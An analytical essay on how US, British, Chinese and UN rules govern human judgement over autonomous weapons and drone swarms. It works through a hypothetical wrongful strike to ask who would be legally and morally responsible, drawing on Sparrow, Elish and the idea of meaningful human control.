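The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the military's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not limit how many drones one operator may supervise or how many strikes that person may authorise. The Pentagon first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, and the January 2023 revision was still the latest published version in late September 2026.

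A US government paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A person has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not have to approve each strike. A commander who sends drones to destroy artillery in a particular valley for the next hour has exercised judgement in this sense, even if nobody sees the individual guns before the drones attack them. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without making it clearer.

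### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it. The table applies these definitions to the four ways of placing the human decision.

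| Design | Class under the directive | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | Semi-autonomous | No |
| One approval for a group | Semi-autonomous, if the operator chose that particular group | No |
| Veto period | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, apart from some defensive systems |
| Limits set in advance | Autonomous | Yes, apart from non-lethal systems such as jammers |

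A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so "all tanks of this model" would not qualify. But the directive sets no maximum size for a group, so one approval could cover three tanks or thirty.

By these definitions, the Swedish test in which a drone chose its own target involved an autonomous weapon. Swarmer's trench missions would be semi-autonomous if the operator orders strikes on positions the scout has already found, and autonomous if the operator gives the order before the scout finds them. Most hand-flown FPV drones seem to fall outside the directive, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually.

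The definitions depend on whether an operator selected the target, regardless of how carefully they did so. A hurried reviewer who approves 97 of 100 nominations and a careful one who approves 92 are both operating semi-autonomous weapons.

### What the reviewers check

Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before a weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it.

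They check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. They also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

Before a weapon enters service, one of the checks requires officials to verify that tests have shown its interface, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgement. This check could limit how many drones one operator controls. Officials could ask how many wrong target nominations an operator catches with five drones and how many with twenty, although the directive doesn't require them to.

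A later increase in the number of drones per operator might also go unreviewed. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but the list does not include the number of drones per operator. A unit that went from five drones per operator to twenty would need a new review only if the increase also substantially changed something on the list.

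Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, although they still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. This exemption is understandable because a person selects every target, but it means that senior officials give the least attention to the design most prone to long queues and hurried approvals.

The directive also exempts some defensive systems from senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect manned bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects, not people. Another covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of such waivers and to report each year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

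### The overdue revision and the new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of a Washington Post report. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

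People who want the directive changed disagree about how far to go. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) and asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. ARI argues this would protect military effectiveness. A law would also be harder to waive than a directive the Pentagon writes for itself. But a minimum of one human approval per strike would not by itself limit how many strikes one person approves in an hour.

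The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising its drone forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 30 September that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had unveiled the new headquarters. The command is not yet operational. A memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets targets of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. A new unified command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

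One of the two is Max Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who said in November that new control software would cut operator workload. The mission they describe, to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly, includes no limit on drones per operator. The memo also set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on careers in robotics. Decisions about those jobs and the training for them could affect an operator's workload sooner than any treaty.

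### Britain, China and Ukraine

Britain's policy sounds stricter than the American one but allows much the same range of designs. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but accepted that this involvement could be real-time supervision or limits that a person sets in advance. One operator could therefore supervise any number of drones if the ministry judged the involvement appropriate.

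China uses a much narrower definition of the weapons it would ban. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, works without human control through the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. Hardly any existing drone has all five. The 2022 paper treated a highly autonomous weapon as acceptable if it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. A drone that continues an attack after jamming cuts its radio link would fail that test but might lack several of the five features, so it would fit neither category. Neither paper proposed a limit on the number of drones per operator.

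Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, names seven countries that led the push for a treaty. Ukraine is not among them, although it has the most combat experience with these drones. Ukraine, Britain, China and Russia are, however, all parties to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks. The protocol obliges them to review whether new weapons are lawful, and it requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to take feasible precautions.

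That duty doesn't specify how many drones one operator may supervise, but it can make a particular number unlawful. Suppose an operator with 100 drones has an average of 4.2 seconds for each target, as in the earlier example. The operator might argue that no better check was feasible in the time. But the duty also applies to the people who plan an attack, and the commander could have assigned more reviewers or launched fewer drones. A court could reasonably find that the commander had created the shortage of time, though it would normally rule long after the strike, and on one attack at a time.

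### A limit on the number of engagements

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to discuss "elements of an instrument" on LAWS. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

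The 18 December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) came closer than any national policy to a limit on strikes. Under the draft, countries should restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, its duration, its area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". They should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapons in time and that software can't significantly change the mission's limits without a person's involvement.

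The proposed limit does not specify a number, so each country would choose its own. It also covers only engagements that the weapon undertakes autonomously, so if an operator approved 500 strikes one by one in a day, none would count towards the limit.

The third gap concerns what counts as one system. Suppose a country allows each system five autonomous engagements. An operator with 20 drones could launch 100 strikes if each drone counts as a system, but only five if they all count as one. The draft describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components, so a swarm whose drones share information and divide up targets could reasonably count as one system, while 20 separate drones under the same operator probably could not. The limit could therefore be stricter for a coordinated swarm than for drones that don't coordinate, even though the operator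 may find the uncoordinated drones harder to follow.

Under another provision of the draft, which bears more directly on an operator's attention, countries should take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible. A cap on approvals or a second reviewer would be such a measure, but the draft requires neither.

The limit on engagements was still in the draft in the summer of 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged countries to keep paragraph 36, which contained this limit and those on targets, time and space. ICRC (2026) also wanted to keep the paragraph, because its detailed measures gave practical guidance on human judgement and control. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

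### What survived in September

The experts' last session ended on Friday 4 September. That day, Reuters reported that diplomats were no longer sure of a result (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted a heavily cut report by consensus that night.

American and Russian diplomats forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). According to Tan's summary for Xinhua, they also removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably, and for users to consider ethics. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

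American diplomats were defending the freedom that Directive 3000.09 already gives their forces when they opposed the requirement for human review. Their objection to reliability is harder to reconcile with the directive, which lists reliability among the Pentagon's principles for AI and requires realistic testing.

Delegates described the adopted text a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text still included a description of an autonomous weapon, a set of prohibitions and a requirement for control and human judgement. France said the missing parts included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of some measures for applying human judgement and control in practice.

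These losses suggest that the group cut at least part of paragraph 36. The delegates' statements do not show whether it cut the limit on the number of engagements. Italy said that the report still contained measures that put human judgement and control into practice, so some of the list may have remained. In any case, the elements are not binding, so an operator would not break international law merely by exceeding such a limit.

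The chair's explanation of paragraph 25, which describes the weapons, matters for group approvals. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, he said a weapon is autonomous if it makes its own choice within a class of targets, but not if people have identified the particular formation to be attacked. His description of such a formation is close to the American definition of a specific target group, and he likewise mentioned no maximum size.

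The two texts differ on weapons that can work with or without a person choosing the targets. The chair emphasised what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, drones that can choose targets alone would count as autonomous weapons even if their operator approves every strike. Auterion's drones may be an example, since the company's chief executive says the whole sequence could already run without a person. Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers do not intend it to choose targets alone in any mode.

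### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

Supporters of a treaty thought the weakened report was still enough to build on. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called on the CCW's Review Conference in November to open negotiations. Austria argued that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, and that countries needed common rules before each developed its own interpretation of the law.

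Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, favours a treaty, but gives a useful, almost hour-by-hour account of how the conference's drafts changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every important term in the draft had an alternative beside it. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, a new draft proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying that it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and that mention had been removed.

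The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that countries will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Russia had given its reasons in September, arguing that existing law fully covers these weapons, that nobody had shown a need for further restrictions, and that each country should decide how its people control them. It also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that attacks cause. At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. In September its delegates had asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, and for countries to share information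 about their practice.

Most governments at the conference replied that the existing rules had not been designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Russia and the United States are right that the law of war already applies, and the December draft affirmed this too. But for an operator with 20 drones, existing law leaves the practical question to each country, and none of the national policies above settles it. The treaty's supporters have a good case that common rules would help, but their proposals mostly concern which targets and places to exclude. An ICRC working paper (2026), for example, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Such a treaty would protect many civilians by removing the hardest judgements from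 software, but an operator could still be given more targets, such as tanks, than one person can check.

### Judgement or control?

Much of the argument in Geneva was about two phrases. Campaigners and the ICRC use "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 popularised in 2013. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person can exercise judgement once, before launch, and have no influence afterwards, whereas control suggests that the person can still understand what the weapon is doing and change it.

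The difference is easiest to see when jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator half an hour before it reaches its target. The commander may have judged the mission carefully, but nobody controls the drone any longer. Under the American phrase, the mission could still be acceptable if the commander knew the area and set sensible limits. Many supporters of the other phrase would object, at least if civilians were nearby.

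The December draft combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it treated as necessary for a weapon to comply with the law. Neither side was satisfied with this compromise. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States objected in 2025 that the law of war does not require "human control", that countries interpret the term differently, and that joining it to judgement leaves even more room for disagreement. On the other side, Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes a January consultation at which some participants wanted people always to keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. One delegation wanted to ban any system that did not allow this.

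In September, delegates used the phrase "control and human judgment" instead. Türkiye stated for the record that this phrase does not create a new legal standard or require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

The United States is right that "meaningful human control" is vague, but so is its preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase settles whether a person who approves a target every 6 seconds is exercising judgement or control, though critics have a better argument that such approvals don't count if the standard is "meaningful". To turn either phrase into a limit, a country would have to specify what an operator must be able to notice, and test how many drones they can supervise while still noticing it.

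### Limits from a supplier and from civil aviation

A company can also try to restrict how armed forces use its software. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

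The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Anthropic's proposed terms concerned whether the military could use its model in autonomous weapons at all, not how many drones an operator could supervise. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that the June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the government has deployed. This would make it harder for a supplier to enforce either kind of limit.

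American civil aviation rules do limit how many drones one person may fly at once. Under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, which covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms), nobody may pilot more than one at a time without a waiver. The same limit applies to the observers who help a pilot keep a drone in sight. Companies that stage light shows with hundreds of drones have flown under such waivers.

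The rule is meant to prevent collisions and injuries on the ground, and it does not govern military strikes. But it requires anyone seeking a waiver to fly more drones to show that the operation will be safe, whereas Directive 3000.09 does not require a commander who adds drones to show that the operator can still judge the targets.

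## Who answers for a wrong strike when one person supervised many drones

None of the main military policies caps the number of drones one operator can supervise, so that number is likely to become a legal issue only after a strike has gone wrong. A hypothetical case can help identify who would have to answer for the deaths.

Suppose an operator supervises twelve drones behind enemy lines. At dusk the software finds twelve lorries parked under trees and nominates them as one group. The operator looks at the picture for 48 seconds, or 4 seconds per lorry, and approves a strike on the whole group, with one drone for each lorry. Eleven drones hit army lorries, but the twelfth hits a farm lorry and kills a family of five sheltering inside.

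An inquiry later finds that the software had rated the farm lorry only 61% likely to be military, but did not show that figure unless the operator tapped on the lorry. The manual warned that recognition was less reliable in poor light. The commander had raised the number of drones per operator from six to twelve that week, despite a trial in which operators with twelve drones caught only 3 of every 10 wrong nominations.

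### The operator

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. The operator thought all twelve lorries belonged to the army, and an honest mistake like this rules out the necessary intent, even if it was careless. If the operator had seen the family and approved the group anyway, they could be guilty.

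Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is harder to judge. Suppose the operator had tapped on the farm lorry, seen the 61% and approved the strike without looking again. ICC judges have generally read their statute as excluding recklessness, but in 2003 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted it as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The same operator could be guilty before one court and not before another. An operator who never saw the figure would have a much better defence, so a display that hides doubtful cases can protect its user from prosecution.

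National military law can punish carelessness as neglect of duty. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. It punished nobody after the Kabul strike. The operator in the invented case could also argue that no reasonable person could have checked twelve lorries properly while watching eleven other drones.

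### The commander

If the commander had personally ordered the attack, a court would need the same proof of intent as for the operator. Command responsibility instead covers crimes by subordinates. Under the ICC's statute, a military commander is liable if they had effective control of the troops, knew or should have known that the troops were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in response.

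It is easier to prove that a commander "should have known" than to prove intent, and the trial results would help. But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and an operator who made an honest mistake did not commit one. The drone's action can't count as that crime either, because the law does not treat a machine as a subordinate who can commit crimes.

The commander could be liable if operators had knowingly approved strikes on civilian vehicles before, and the commander had read the reports and done nothing. Even then, a conviction would not be certain. In 2018, ICC appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason they gave was that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

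Doubling the number of drones despite the trial results is strong evidence that the commander failed to take feasible precautions. That failure would breach the law of war, but it would not necessarily be a crime.

### The developers and testers

Product liability doesn't usually depend on intent. In an American court, the victims' relatives would generally have to prove that the software had an unsafe design or inadequate warnings, and that this caused the deaths. Their best argument would be that the company could have displayed the hidden 61% beside the lorry at almost no cost. The company would reply that its manual warned about poor light and that the army chose to attack at dusk.

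A US lawsuit against the companies that built the drones would probably be dismissed early. Since 1988 the Supreme Court has protected military suppliers from liability if they follow detailed specifications approved by the government and disclose the dangers they know about. Relatives of people killed when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1992, holding that neither the government nor the companies could be sued over deaths in combat.

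Testers influence what everyone else can be expected to know. If they had tested the software only at midday, the commander would have had no figures for dusk. A tester who hid bad results could face a charge such as fraud, but convicting them over the deaths would be much harder.

### The state

A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces and may owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In the farm lorry case, a claim against the state is the strongest option because the relatives' government could treat the commander's decision, the design of the display and the 48-second review as a single failure to verify the target.

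A claim against the attacking state can fail if the state persuades a court that the mistake was reasonable and that nobody could feasibly have checked more. There may also be no court to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012, it ruled that states are generally immune from suits in foreign courts over what their forces do in war.

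States sometimes pay without accepting blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting legal liability. Such a payment helps the families, but it doesn't identify who made the fatal mistake, and a state that can easily afford it may change nothing.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In the farm lorry case, most of the obstacles to liability come from the wording of particular laws, which governments could change. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that weapons with more autonomy would raise a moral problem that changing these laws could not solve. This problem, now known as the responsibility gap, arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

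Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies "like vermin". Relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and considers who could be blamed:

- **The programmers** may have disclosed that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control everything it does. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
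- **The commander** resembles an artillery officer, who accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the commander for that choice.
- **The machine** cannot be punished unless it can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear full responsibility.

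The farm lorry case only partly fits this argument, because the software misclassified a vehicle and had no reasons of its own for killing the family. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that requiring human approval for lethal force avoids the problem in the short to medium term. He expects military pressure to eventually remove that requirement. He also asks whether a pilot is to blame for relying on a computer that wrongly identified an aircraft as hostile. An operator who relies on software to pick out twelve lorries is in much the same position.

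### Can someone else fill the gap?

One reply to Sparrow is that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, even if they didn't cause it. This could work for resignations, discipline or compensation. It would not work well for criminal punishment, which normally depends on what a person knew and did, and agreeing to answer for a drone doesn't give an officer control over it.

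The law may have better tools. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that courts have long dealt with people who use others to do harm. It recommends the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might apply to autonomous weapons. These doctrines are most promising in cases where a commander deliberately uses a drone to kill civilians. They are less useful in the case of the farm lorry, because nobody wanted to harm the family.

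*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them, arguing that no such weapon can exist. If this is right, and a drone isn't morally responsible, then the decisions belong to the people who built and used it. This account is persuasive for current drones, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame among those people.

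Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of autonomous weapons in principle and argue that the crucial moral question is whether they redistribute the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible. If drones put civilians at much less risk than artillery would, that is a serious argument for using them, even if blame is sometimes hard to assign. But armies also need to establish who made a mistake because otherwise they will find it harder to prevent the next one.

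States can fill part of the gap by paying compensation and changing their procedures. The gap that remains in the farm lorry case exists mainly because several people each did something short of a crime. The operator hurried, the commander assigned too many drones and the developers hid a useful number. A law that punished commanders for knowingly giving operators more targets than they can check would close much of this gap without a theory of machine responsibility.

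### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow worries that nobody can fairly be blamed, but investigators and the public may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people with only limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

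Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the tank's water level, and another reading wrongly suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, but managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks, and workers had been told to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

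A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but they later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. According to the police, the driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone. The nearest person can therefore be partly to blame, even if others are not held responsible enough.

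The operator in the farm lorry case is in a similar position. The approval is a single act with a recorded name and time, while the commander's decision to double the number of drones is spread over a week of meetings and messages. An army could describe the deaths as operator error, which would be true but incomplete. A court might find nobody guilty of a crime while the army disciplined the operator, so both Sparrow's problem and Elish's would remain.

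### Two conditions for meaningful control

An army can reduce both problems by making sure beforehand that someone is actually in control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) warn that a person in the loop may lack the information, options or mental capacity to influence what matters. Criminal liability normally requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so making such a person responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

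They propose two necessary conditions, based on an account of free will in which people control their actions if they can respond to reasons:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A family climbing into a lorry is such a fact.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

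The table shows how both conditions apply to fleets of different sizes. As in the earlier examples, each drone raises a targeting decision every ten minutes, and a careful review takes 45 seconds.

| | 2 drones | 12 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one operator's time needed for careful reviews | 15% | 90% | 750% |
| Tracking: would the system respond to the family? | Probably, if they are visible, because the operator has time to watch and call off the drone | Only if the software detects them or the operator happens to be looking | Almost only if the software detects them |
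| Tracing: who understood enough to answer for the strike? | The operator, if trained in the software's limits | The commander who set the number; the operator only in part | The commander or developers, if they knew how often the software makes mistakes here; otherwise nobody |

An operator can lack control even with few drones. Someone with two drones would fail the tracing condition if nobody had explained that the software is unreliable at dusk. Someone with twelve might meet it if they reviewed each lorry separately and had enough time to do so. But the operator here approved the whole group in 48 seconds, giving each lorry about as little time as someone supervising 100 drones could give.

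A fleet of 100 drones could also pass this test, for example against warships in waters that civilian vessels avoid. The commander would have to know the software's error rate there and set tight limits. The strikes would then trace back to the commander, and the operator's hurried approvals would add little.

Critics could object that the conditions are too easy to satisfy on paper because they don't specify how well a person must understand the system. An army could claim to meet them by naming a general who had attended one briefing. A practical test would be to ask that person before the mission which mistakes the software is likely to make, and compare the answer with trial results.

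### What an investigation needs

An investigator can't tell which of these explanations is right if the only record is an approval and its time. The table lists what the records should contain.

| Record | What it would help to establish about the farm lorry |
|---|---|
| The operator's screen, with the age of each picture | Whether the family or any civilian markings were visible |
| Time spent on each target, and which ones the operator enlarged | Whether the 48 seconds covered all twelve lorries or mostly one |
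| The software's nomination, its confidence and whether it displayed that figure | Whether the operator could have known about the 61% |
| Other alerts waiting at that moment, and hours on duty | Whether the operator was rushed or tired |
| The drone's video, position and radio contact until impact | Whether anyone could still have called it off |
| Software version, test results and the order assigning twelve drones | What the developers and the commander knew |

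Storage should not be a serious obstacle. At 2 megabits a second, an ordinary rate for compressed video, twelve feeds take up about 11 gigabytes an hour. Even 100 feeds over an eight-hour shift take up 720 gigabytes, which fits on one inexpensive disk. The last seconds before a strike are harder to preserve, because the impact usually destroys the drone's memory and jamming may stop the drone from sending the video. The control station should therefore record when contact ended as well as everything it received.

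A complete log can show that a lorry was on the screen for 4 seconds, but not that the operator noticed it. An eye tracker would help, although people can look directly at something and still miss it. A log that records the operator's actions second by second but few of the commander's could also strengthen the moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for failures they had little control over. Investigators need the staffing orders and trial results as much as the screen recording, and copies should be kept outside the unit, where its members can't alter them.

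### Box V of the UN draft

Box V of the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) covers accountability. It affirms that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability through a responsible human chain of command, act against violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. The draft says only that they "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

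Box V covers only weapons that select their own targets. It is unclear whether the attack on the farm lorry would count, since the software put the group together but a person approved it.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the principle that responsibility stays with people, but argued that it means little without meaningful human control. States then disagreed about the details on 2 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Türkiye wanted to replace "must ensure" individual accountability with "should ensure", because it considered it unsettled which individual is criminally responsible when a system selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Russia called the paragraph on investigations an attempt to interfere in countries' internal affairs. The United States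 argued that the paragraph presented good practice as a legal obligation. It also suggested listing measures against automation bias under accountability, which would at least have connected an operator's working conditions with blame.

Pakistan replied that the paragraph left each state free to choose its own procedures, and that states already had a duty to investigate serious violations. It also argued that nobody can establish individual accountability after a strike unless the system's behaviour is traceable and explainable. The chair agreed that the draft included traceability, predictability and reliability for this reason. The next day, according to the United Nations, he presented a version that shortened the paragraph on investigations to its essentials.

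The report that the group adopted on 4 September still contained measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told a later United Nations meeting, but Human Rights Watch found that it no longer mentioned explainability or traceability. Pakistan had the better argument here. If a state's drones keep no record of what the software recommended, investigators will have to rely mostly on the operator's approval as evidence, even if the state has promised to hold people accountable.

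### Fewer people who can refuse

The farm lorry was hit by mistake, but a commander might also deliberately order an attack on civilians. Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but when one person controls many drones, fewer people are in a position to refuse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies, but he fears that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to carry out their orders. He suggests that oversight may have to involve branches of government other than the executive.

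DroneXL connects the warning with footage broadcast in China in January 2026, in which a single soldier directed 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. The site argues that going from 200 drones to 20,000 is an engineering and software problem, not a conceptual one.

Having fewer operators can reduce the chance that anyone refuses an unlawful order, but each refusal then stops more drones. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If twelve operators fly one drone each, the chance that at least one refuses is 72%. If one operator controls all twelve drones, the chance is only 10%, but a refusal stops all of them. In both cases, refusals stop an average of 1.2 drones.

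The main difference is therefore that with twelve operators, someone is much more likely to object, report the order and perhaps persuade others than with one. This matters more than the average number of drones that refusals stop. A leader who plans a crime can also choose the operator, and it is much easier to find one person who will obey than a hundred.

A large fleet still needs support staff, as the Northrop Grumman trial showed, and any of them could refuse to help, though they may not know what the target is until it is too late. Involving many people has also not reliably prevented atrocities. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians. Some soldiers refused to take part, and a helicopter crew saved some of the villagers, but the killing had already gone on for hours.

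Software could also block unlawful orders, such as an attack on a listed hospital. This would help prevent mistakes, but a leader who controls the software may be able to remove the block. Concentrated control might also make it easier to assign blame, because a log could link every strike to one person's order. That would deter a leader who expects to face a court, but not one who also controls the courts.

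A state could let one person supervise 100 drones but require a second person, in a different chain of command, to approve any use of their weapons. Nuclear forces already use two-person rules to prevent unauthorised launches. Such a rule would slow down urgent defence, so a state might exempt interceptors that attack only uncrewed drones. For attacks on people or in towns, the delay would be worth accepting because a second person could refuse the strike.
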